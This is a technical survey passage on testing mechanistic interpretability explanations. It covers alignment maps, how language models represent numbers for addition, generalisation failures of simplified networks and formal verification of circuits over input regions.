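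Another of Yavuz's experiments illustrates why it helps to combine criteria, because an explanation passed four tests before a fifth undermined it. Setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of individual neurons were close to additive, and they carried over to new questions. These results suggest that the neurons store something about the answer. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, hardly anything changed, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question.

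### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

The exclusive-or searches matched variables to individual neurons. In larger networks, information about a variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates between base and source and convert the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens without this restriction.

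They prove that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order.

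The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable and return activations that lead to the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Like a lookup table, it still scores perfectly over every base and source.

The clearest experiment uses networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Each input has six groups of numbers. P is true if the first two groups are equal, Q if the middle two are equal, and R if the last two are equal. The correct output is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the intermediate results of the first formula in their second layer, and others to store those of the second formula there.

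With linear maps, the formula that a network had learned scored perfectly in that layer. The other formula scored about 75% in networks trained on the first formula and about 65% in those trained on the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both kinds of network, so interchange intervention accuracy could no longer identify the right algorithm.

A perfect map may exist but be hard to find. In a related task with four groups of numbers, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that stores the first group. Its accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. The map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but not 1.28 million, which suggests it was too small for the complicated function in the proof. But for an algorithm that compares the groups in pairs, the non-linear maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

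The results were more extreme in Pythia models. For the two-names task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task. Non-linear maps reached 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover models with random weights, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

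Sutter and colleagues first tested on sentences that were not in the training set but contained the same names. When they tested with different names, the map for the random network failed, while the trained network still had a perfect score with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a linear map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also treats success on new kinds of input as an answer to the worry that anything can be mapped onto anything. It adds that the right restrictions on maps may depend on the network, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

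For a task with a small input space, a researcher should therefore not train the map on every input, even though an exact score needs all of them. They could train it on some inputs and report exact scores separately for those and the rest. Splitting the pairs of base and source at random would not be enough, because the same inputs would appear in both sets, like the names in the first test. Exclusive or has only four inputs, so very few can be held out.

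Restricting researchers to linear maps does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made a Pythia model appear to follow this rule. One direction in the activations separated masculine from feminine subjects, an unrelated direction controlled the verb, and the map combined the two into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate changed the verb according to the subject's gender, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb form.

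They found the same pattern for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Interventions on it in the language model Llama 3.1 8B changed the sum as predicted, but deleting the two coordinates involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use those coordinates, but not proof, because other parts might have compensated for the loss. They also note that such an alignment could be false even if it were the only one that fit, so a criterion strict enough to leave a single explanation would not guarantee that it was right.

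## All two-digit sums in large language models

A large language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, but researchers can test every input in a small subset. They take a prompt template such as "a+b=" and fill in every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. This gives 10,000 prompts, fewer than the modulo-113 network has inputs. A score averaged over all of them is exact for that template and range.

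Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran three models on all two-digit sums. The largest answer is 198, and all three models treat every number up to 198 as a single token, so each answer takes one prediction.

| Model | Text before the sum | Accuracy | Wrong answers (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | "Output ONLY a number." | 80.5% | 1,950 |
| Pythia-6.9B | "Output ONLY a number." | 77.2% | 2,280 |
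| Llama 3.1 8B | "The following is a correct addition problem." | 98.0% | 200 |

The models did significantly worse when the prompt contained only the sum, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tried some introductions and settled on these. The accuracies are exact, but they apply to wordings that the researchers chose partly because the models did well on them.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number a by nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The values with period 10 depend only on the last digit, and those with period 2 depend only on whether the number is odd or even. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle, and combining the circle with the steady increase of a makes a helix, which gives the explanation its name.

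The models then add with a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the neurons combine the two helices, and Nanda and colleagues left the same gap in their explanation of the modulo-113 network.

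The explanation predicts which wrong answers should have relatively high logits. For 47 + 38 = 85, suppose each candidate answer's logit is the sum of four equally weighted cosines, one per period.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
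| 185 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The answers 75 and 95 match 85 much more closely than 84 and 86 do, and only the plain value of the number can separate 85 from 185. GPT-J's mistakes fit the first part of this prediction. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

A forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low, but only in the 4,500 of the 10,000 cells where the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were not significantly more concentrated in these cells than the other errors were. They concluded that the fault lies in how GPT-J turns the helix into logits. The logits have a strong period of 10 and a slight tilt towards smaller numbers, which would also explain why GPT-J fails more often when a and b are large.

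### Which results cover the grid

The accuracies and error counts cover all 10,000 prompts, but the main interventions do not. To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in the first number. They ran one prompt, replaced the activations for its first number with the fitted helix for the other prompt's first number, and measured how much the logit of the other prompt's answer rose. In the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations, so the helix recovered 86% of the effect. A nine-component summary that keeps as much of the variation in the activations as possible raised it by only 6.13.

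The experiments used only prompts that the model answers correctly. This excludes about a fifth of the sums for GPT-J, mostly those with large numbers, where the explanation may well be weakest. A complete test would need 990,000 combinations per layer (100 first numbers, 99 replacements for each, and 100 second numbers).

A sensible check against overfitting was to fit the helix to 80% of the numbers and intervene with the remaining 20%, which made no meaningful difference. Shuffling the numbers before fitting removed the helix's effect.

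The explanation recovers less of the model's performance at the level of neurons. GPT-J still completed 80% of prompts when Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their averages. They then replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves and straight-line terms in a, b and a + b, which preserved roughly 75% of the remaining performance. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of about 60% of sums still completed.

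The choice of metric mattered here too. Ablating some neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the logit rose a lot on a few prompts and not at all on others. A map of the change for every pair of numbers would show whether they are right.

They also tested whether GPT-J could add by moving along a straight line, this time using every pair. A line fitted the number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions on the line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and any error above 0.5 rounds to the wrong whole number.

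### A collection of rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues explained some of the same models differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations, using numbers from 0 to 300 and no introductory text. For addition in the Llama models, this gives a grid of 90,601 prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each important neuron over the grid and found that many neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron, for example, is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those answers. They conclude that the model uses many such rules rather than a single algorithm. The rules each add a little to the correct answer's logit, and together they usually make it the largest.

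Each type of rule has its own shape on the grid. The counts below are for numbers from 0 to 99.

| Condition for the neuron to be active | Shape | Cells out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| a is between 20 and 49 | Band parallel to one side | 3,000 |
| a is even | Stripes parallel to one side | 5,000 |
| a + b is between 150 and 180 | Diagonal band | 1,054 |
| a + b ends in 5 | Diagonal lines, ten cells apart | 1,000 |
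| a equals b | One diagonal in the other direction | 100 |

Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules by comparing the cells that a rule covers with an equal number of the neuron's most active cells. They counted a neuron as following the rule if at least 60% of the cells overlapped, a threshold they chose by estimating the number of false matches by hand. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The overlaps are exact for the grid, but a neuron can match a rule even if the rule doesn't cover 40% of its most active cells.

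The two explanations partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 has a period of 10, so it fits both. They differ on the diagonal where a equals b. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a neuron adds separate terms in a, b and a + b, and no such total can single out that diagonal. Nikankin and colleagues give an example of a neuron that does, but it comes from subtraction in Llama 3 8B, where it promotes the answer 0, so it doesn't refute the formula for addition in GPT-J.

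Nikankin and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.96 for their Llama 3 8B circuit. They calculated the averages for mean ablation from every prompt on the grid, but scored the circuit on only 100 correctly answered prompts per operation. The score also depends on the correct answer's logit as a share of the largest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the share is 0.96 even though the model answers incorrectly, so a faithfulness of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of sums right.

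This score tests which parts matter, regardless of the rules they follow. To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons of one type and compared accuracy on 100 prompts that met the rule's condition with accuracy on 100 that did not. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the matching prompts, and by less on the others. This is good evidence that the neurons matter more on the prompts their rule covers. But the test removes neurons instead of replacing them with idealised rules, so its result can't be compared with the 75% for the fitted waves.

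The rules explain mistakes less well. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower. A difference that small would be worth checking on the whole grid.

### What the average hides

Nikankin and colleagues found that GPT-J answered 64% of divisions correctly but only 23% of additions. They used whole-number division and ignored remainders, so the answer is 0 whenever the first number is smaller than the second. This is true for exactly half of the pairs, so a model that always answered 0 would score 50%.

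Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an even sharper boundary. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August, for all 12 months and every gap from 1 to 24 months. The model answered 65.3% of these 288 prompts correctly, including all 66 that stay within the calendar year but only 55% of the 222 that run past December.

Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama answers month questions by first adding ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 into February. If the model instead moved around a circle of 12 months, nothing would make December a special case. When the researchers moved activations from the month questions into ordinary sums, the model answered in over 60% of cases with the predicted total, such as 14, or that total plus 100. The extra 100 matches the tie in the helix table, where 85 and 185 have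 the same cosines.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Each belongs to a group with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The table gives the results for every sum of two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Neurons left active in layer 18 | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.60% | 540 |
| Only the 28 | 86.36% | 1,364 |
| All except the 28 | 24.11% | 7,589 |

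The 28 neurons account for most of what the layer contributes, though all the other layers stayed intact. A map of the errors shows that most of the extra errors occur when both numbers are large, which the average of 86.36% could not show. Feucht and colleagues infer that they missed some neurons with long periods, which help to separate large sums.

An exact score can still change between runs. Elsewhere, Feucht and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.2% for the unaltered model on the same grid. Sampling cannot explain a gap of 260 sums, so some detail of the set-up must have differed.

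Grid plots also show what a neuron can compute in one step. A neuron that adds a value for a to a value for b, and is active when the total is positive, cannot be active on exactly the cells on the diagonal a + b = 42. The cells 30 + 12 and 31 + 11 are both on that diagonal, and they use the same four values as 30 + 11 and 31 + 12, whose sums are 41 and 43. If the neuron is active on the first two cells, the four values have a positive total, so it must also be active on at least one of the other two.

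Llama's neurons multiply two totals instead, so their activation patterns can take other shapes. In questions about the time of day, one factor of one neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other factor responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Both conditions hold in only 50 of the grid's 1,152 cells, each isolated from the others.

Two other neurons track whether the total is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues silenced only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. The helix table predicts this shift, because removing the period-2 column cuts 85's lead over 84 and 86 from 2.88 to 0.88.

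### Other wordings and operations

These scores apply only to one prompt template and one range of numbers. GPT-J's accuracy on addition was 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study and 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used larger numbers and a barer prompt. Even if GPT-J got 80.5% of the two-digit sums right with the barer prompt, its accuracy on the other sums in that study would be only about 16%.

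The range of numbers can also affect which periods researchers find. In GPT-J's representations of 360 consecutive numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clear period of 2. This period disappeared from the analysis when they included one more number, although later interventions confirmed that the model uses it.

Feucht and colleagues tested their 28 neurons on new wordings of the questions about times and months.

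| Question | All neurons in layer 18 | Only the 28 | All except the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, original wording | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Time, told by a former soldier | 86.3% | 78.8% | 48.4% |
| Time of a flight | 39.5% | 20.3% | 23.0% |
| Month, original wording | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Month of a birthday | 50.8% | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| Month of a birth | 18.8% | 27.1% | 13.2% |

Silencing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy under every wording, so the model uses them in all six cases, but they are not always enough on their own. For the flight question, the model was less accurate with only these neurons in the layer than with them removed. For the month of a birth, however, silencing everything else in the layer improved accuracy. The flight percentages correspond to 552 prompts and those for the original wording to 576, so the flight test apparently left out one of the 24 gaps.

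The helix transfers to some operations better than others. For subtracting 23, it recovered 95% of the effect of the real activations in GPT-J, but for multiplying by 1.5 it recovered only 66%, less than the general-purpose summary. It also did worse than that summary for whole-number division by 5 and for solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may use additional representations of numbers for these tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

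### Longer numbers

Testing every sum soon becomes impossible as numbers get longer. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They sampled 10,000 of the roughly 7 × 10²⁹ possible sums. By the rule for clean tests, a sample of this size could easily miss any kind of failure that affects fewer than 3 in 10,000 sums.

Wen and colleagues propose that the errors come from carrying, because the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the true value is 1.02 and noise reduces the estimate to 0.98, the model carries 0 instead of 1 and the digit comes out one too low. Errors should therefore cluster where the true value is close to a whole number, and the researchers found that they do.

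Kantamneni and Tegmark had ruled out carrying as the cause of GPT-J's two-digit errors, but the two findings can both be right because Qwen3-4B writes a long sum one digit at a time, while GPT-J produces a two-digit sum as a single token. However, *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in some models that treat a three-digit number as one token.

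*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives more direct evidence that tokenisation affects the representations models learn, using models trained on addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, the models had to compute sums modulo 1,000 and developed circular representations. With single-token answers, several strategies worked, and the representation a model learned depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Every answer in the two-digit grid is one token, so finding a helix in one model there is weak evidence that another model uses one.

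## Explanations that pass on samples and fail on other inputs

When a task has too many inputs to list, even a huge sample will miss an explanation's failures if it leaves out the kind of input where they occur. Two studies measured failures that a sample had missed, one by testing simplified networks on new kinds of input and the other by using proofs to cover every point in a region around a few known inputs.

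### Simplified copies of a bracket network

Interpretability researchers often simplify a network's activations, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, and then infer an algorithm from the result. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this practice by putting the simplified activations back into the network and checking whether it still gave the same answers.

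In the main task, a network reads a sequence of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep, and predicts which type closes next. After "( [ ]", for example, only the round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be round. The network trained on 200,000 sequences. There are about 35 million balanced patterns of 32 brackets, and choosing a type for each pair gives roughly 2 × 10²⁸ possible sequences of that length.

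It has two layers with one attention head each. Plots of its activations suggest that the first head works out how deeply each bracket is nested, and that the second finds the most recent opening bracket at the right depth. The second head does this by comparing a list of 32 numbers for the current position (the query) with a similar list for each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

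- They found the directions in which the keys and queries of 1,000 training sequences varied most, and discarded the rest.
- They sorted the same keys and queries into clusters, and replaced each new one with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which requires no data.

A simplified copy of the network that kept only four of the 32 dimensions gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the copy often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. On more deeply nested sequences, the original was right about 75% of the time. A copy with eight dimensions made similar mistakes to the original at familiar depths but did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone relying on these copies would therefore expect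 the network to generalise worse than it does.

The third simplification erred in the other direction: it was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper sequences, though it matched the network on new patterns. The network sometimes gives the correct bracket the most attention but still answers wrongly because it also attends to other brackets. The simplification removes the attention to those other brackets.

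The strongest directions in the keys and queries capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These may be enough for easy sequences, but they cannot separate a bracket at depth 4 from one at depth 6. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to deeper sequences as well might close some of the gap. Some might remain, because a feature can strongly affect the answer and still vary too little to be among the strongest directions.

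Part of this gap comes from an unusual choice of sample. The test sequences with familiar patterns had at most 30 brackets, since longer patterns hardly ever repeat. Friedman and colleagues also drew a random sample from the training distribution. Almost all of its patterns were new, and the results on it were nearly identical to those for long sequences with new patterns. An ordinary random sample would therefore have exposed the failure on new patterns. Only the failure on deeper nesting required inputs from outside the training distribution to expose it.

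### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on larger networks that predict the next character of code. They trained these networks on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions.

The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function. One head seems to find the earlier occurrence of a name and help copy what followed it. Reducing this head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. A test on Java alone would have shown that this simplification was poor, but would have underestimated the error on the other languages.

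Some new inputs exposed no failure. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the next bracket. In a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified networks did as well on a verb in new combinations as on familiar instructions, and only slightly worse on longer instructions.

A drop in agreement can also be noise. Rai and colleagues test whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another, and they count a transfer as failed only if the drop exceeds what resampling the prompts could produce. This check is easy for the bracket results because each test set of new patterns or depths had 20,000 sequences, which keeps the sampling error of a percentage below about one point.

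### Verifying a region

Friedman and colleagues could only test more samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a circuit matches its network on infinitely many inputs. The inputs are images, and the region consists of every image in which no pixel differs by more than ε from one of three chosen images. A circuit is input-robust if, for every image z in the region,

|circuit's output on z − network's output on z| ≤ δ

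where δ is the tolerance. The parts outside the circuit stay at zero, and for classification the output is the logit of the correct class.

Testing inputs one at a time cannot show that an explanation holds on every possible input. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and setting each one to its lowest or highest permitted value gives about 10²³⁶ images. Testing all of these would still leave out images with pixel values in between, where a neuron may switch on or off.

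Suppose a network with a single input x outputs ReLU(x) + 10 × ReLU(x − 0.5), and a circuit keeps only the first neuron. At x = 0.5 the second neuron outputs 0, so the circuit and the network agree exactly. At x = 0.6 the second neuron adds 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the circuit passes on the sample x = 0.5 but is not input-robust over the region from 0.4 to 0.6. With a tolerance of 2, it is input-robust over that region. The proof covers every input there, because if x is at most 0.6, then x − 0.5 is at most 0.1, so the difference is at most 1.

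A verification program carries bounds like this through every layer. To compare a circuit with its network, the researchers join the two into one network that feeds both the same image, and the program bounds the difference between their outputs. If a neuron could be either on or off within the region, the bound must cover both cases and may become too loose. The program can then split the cases and bound each more tightly. The number of cases can double with every neuron split this way, so a check may not finish in time. In this study, a check could end in a proof, a counterexample or, after 45 seconds, no answer.

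The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. The sampling version accepts a removal if the circuit stays within the tolerance on the three images. The provable version accepts it only if the program proves that the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region.

### How often the sampled circuits broke

The researchers tested small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images used to guide taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For MNIST they removed single neurons, and for the other datasets they removed filters, which detect a small pattern anywhere in an image. The tolerance was 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 5 for GTSRB and 0.92 for TaxiNet. The counts of broken circuits below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude the nine checks that timed out.

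| Dataset | Parts in network | ε | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that broke | Size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 80 of 99 (81%) | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 53 of 99 (54%) | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 92 of 127 (72%) | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 86 of 95 (91%) | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

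In total, 311 of 420 sampled circuits broke somewhere in the region, although all of them had passed on the three images at its centre. None of the proven circuits broke, but the search guarantees that. Their size is more informative, since on average they needed only about one to three more parts than the sampled circuits. On MNIST, the proven circuit typically had four neurons that were not in the sampled one and was missing about one that was.

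The sampling method was a weak baseline because it tested only the three images themselves. Testing nearby images, either random or adversarial, might have caught many of these failures in far less time than a proof takes.

The share of circuits that break also depends on the test. On MNIST, 81% of the sampled circuits broke when the correct class's logit had to stay within 2 points of the network's. When the circuit only had to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original lead, 27% broke. Under either test, a circuit can count as broken even if it still gives the right answer.

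Larger input regions make it harder to leave components out of a circuit. When ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, every sampled circuit failed on some input in the region, and the proven circuits grew from an average of 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 left the proven circuits with an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters, which is too many for the circuits to explain much.

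### Altered internal values

The first set of proofs varies the image and keeps the parts outside the circuit at zero. A second set keeps the image fixed and lets those parts take any combination of values that some image in the region would produce. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for all of these combinations. This is a milder form of the worst-case ablation used for the largest of four numbers, because the values must all come from the same nearby image.

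The researchers compared circuits found this way with circuits found by zero and mean ablation. They used larger regions than before for every dataset except MNIST, and different tolerances for most of the datasets.

| Dataset | Broke, found by zero ablation | Broke, found by mean ablation | Size, zero ablation | Size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 44% | 20.0 | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
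| CIFAR-10 | 54% | 67% | 65.1 | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 62% | 60% | 32.6 | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 43% | 37% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits for MNIST and TaxiNet were smaller than those found by zero ablation. Nearby images produce internal values close to the original ones, but zero may be far from them. The CIFAR-10 percentages are the least certain, because 31% of the checks for that dataset timed out.

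### Four meanings of "minimal"

A search that removes parts one at a time can stop too early. In the paper's example, six parts each compute one bit from the inputs x1 and x2, and the network outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of the six bits. Part 1 computes x2, parts 2 and 3 compute x1, parts 4 and 5 compute x1 XOR x2, and part 6 is always 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x2.

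| Kind of minimal circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The simple search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Under ordinary scores, adding parts can break a working circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a circuit whose mismatch with the model rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 when the circuit grew.

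The researchers prove that the property holds if a circuit must withstand changes to the image and to the internal values at once, with the internal values drawn from a region at least as large. The proof also assumes that internal values from two images can always be combined into a set that a single image could produce. Real networks may not satisfy this assumption, because neurons that read the same pixels cannot vary independently.

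To find the smallest circuit, the program instead looks for small groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must include at least one part from each group, so the fewest parts that cover all the groups give a lower limit on circuit size. Some of the circuits found by the simple search on MNIST matched this limit.

Even strong forms of minimality do not make an explanation unique. The example has five subset-minimal circuits: part 1 alone, and the four pairs that combine part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5. These circuits describe different calculations, as the competing XOR circuits did.

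### An exact average and a worst point

Testing a complete list of inputs and verifying a region both cover "every input", but they give different information. A complete run of the modulo-113 task gives exact averages as well as the worst pair. Verification only establishes whether every point in a region stays within a tolerance. If some points don't, they might fill half the region or almost none of it. Repeating the check with different tolerances can narrow down the size of the worst error, but not how common large errors are.

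The verified inputs also differ in scope. The list for addition modulo 113 contains every input to the task, but each MNIST circuit is verified only around three images of one digit, and the next three images have a separate circuit. The 100 circuits therefore do not explain how the network recognises digits in general. Similarly, verification around the training sequences would not have exposed the failures that Friedman and colleagues found at greater depths, because the deeper sequences lie outside any such region.

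Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, combined both kinds of coverage in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and a circuit with three connections was right on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. For each prompt, Somani also proved that the answer would survive any change of up to 0.01 in each of the final activations. Only one linear step follows these activations, so the largest safe change has an exact formula:

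safe change = lead of the correct answer ÷ total difference between the two answers' output weights

The smallest safe change on any prompt was 0.01515, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds. But Somani partly built the circuit for this purpose, by removing a normalisation step from the model, replacing an attention head with a short program and retraining that program's output. The proof therefore applies to the modified model. For a similar task with brackets, an unmodified search found a circuit that matched the model exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

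### Whether the worst points matter

The worst point in a region may be an image that no camera would produce. In the traffic-sign experiment, 72% of the sampled circuits broke inside a region with ε = 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring values in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so a region that small contains no 8-bit image other than the one at its centre. These failures may be irrelevant to someone who wants to know how the network classifies normal photographs of signs.

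They still count against the claim that the circuit computes the same thing as the network. If a change too small to store in a file makes the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by more than 5 points, something outside the circuit influences the network's output, even if it made little difference on the three images.

Bad cases can also turn up among ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published language-model circuits by resample ablation. For each circuit, it combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values and measured the divergence between the circuit's and the model's probabilities, where 0 means a perfect match. On the two-names task, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst prompts were everyday sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace, so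 parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts.

Some of these failures may come from the test itself. In a task of completing code documentation, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt. It contained a parameter called "file", which the circuit tended to predict. This looks like the spoofing that Li and Janson described, where a replacement inserts false information. The third circuit, which completes a span of years, did much better. Its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

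Researchers can also choose a target between the average and the worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 independent draws are enough to bound the 99th percentile of the mismatch with 95% confidence. The bound is the 99.5th percentile of the mismatches in those draws. It does not cover the worst 1% of inputs, which is reasonable unless an attacker might be looking for them.

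### The cost for larger networks

Finding a circuit proven to hold for altered images took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as finding one tested only on samples. For CIFAR-10, the search for a proven circuit averaged about 41 seconds per filter. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so testing them one by one at that speed would take more than two weeks, and each check would be much harder on such a large network. A binary search would need about seven checks for 72 filters, but it guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

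*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that verification programs now handle image networks with millions of weights but still struggle with transformers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) cites this difficulty as the reason provable circuit discovery, like the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues, remains limited to small models.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to language models one layer at a time. They studied replacement networks, which imitate a layer's activations using a small number of readable features. For each layer, they built a region around the activations produced by rewordings of a sentence and bounded the largest error the replacement could make inside that region. These guarantees do not cover the computation from the sentence to the layer, because current verifiers cannot carry a region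 of inputs through the whole model.

Training the replacement for one layer of GPT-2 with verification in mind lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest throughout the region. This may be partly due to the model itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

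A guarantee about the choice of examples takes less computation than one about the inputs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats an existing circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the parts that the search selects consistently. If each example has a 90% chance of being left out, and the search selects a part in more than 90% of the subsets, the paper's formula guarantees that the part stays in the circuit after any four examples are added, removed or swapped. The method works on GPT-2 and on much larger image networks than the ones above. Because the subsets are random, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It covers only whether the search keeps selecting the same parts, so a search that made the same mistake on every subset would also pass.
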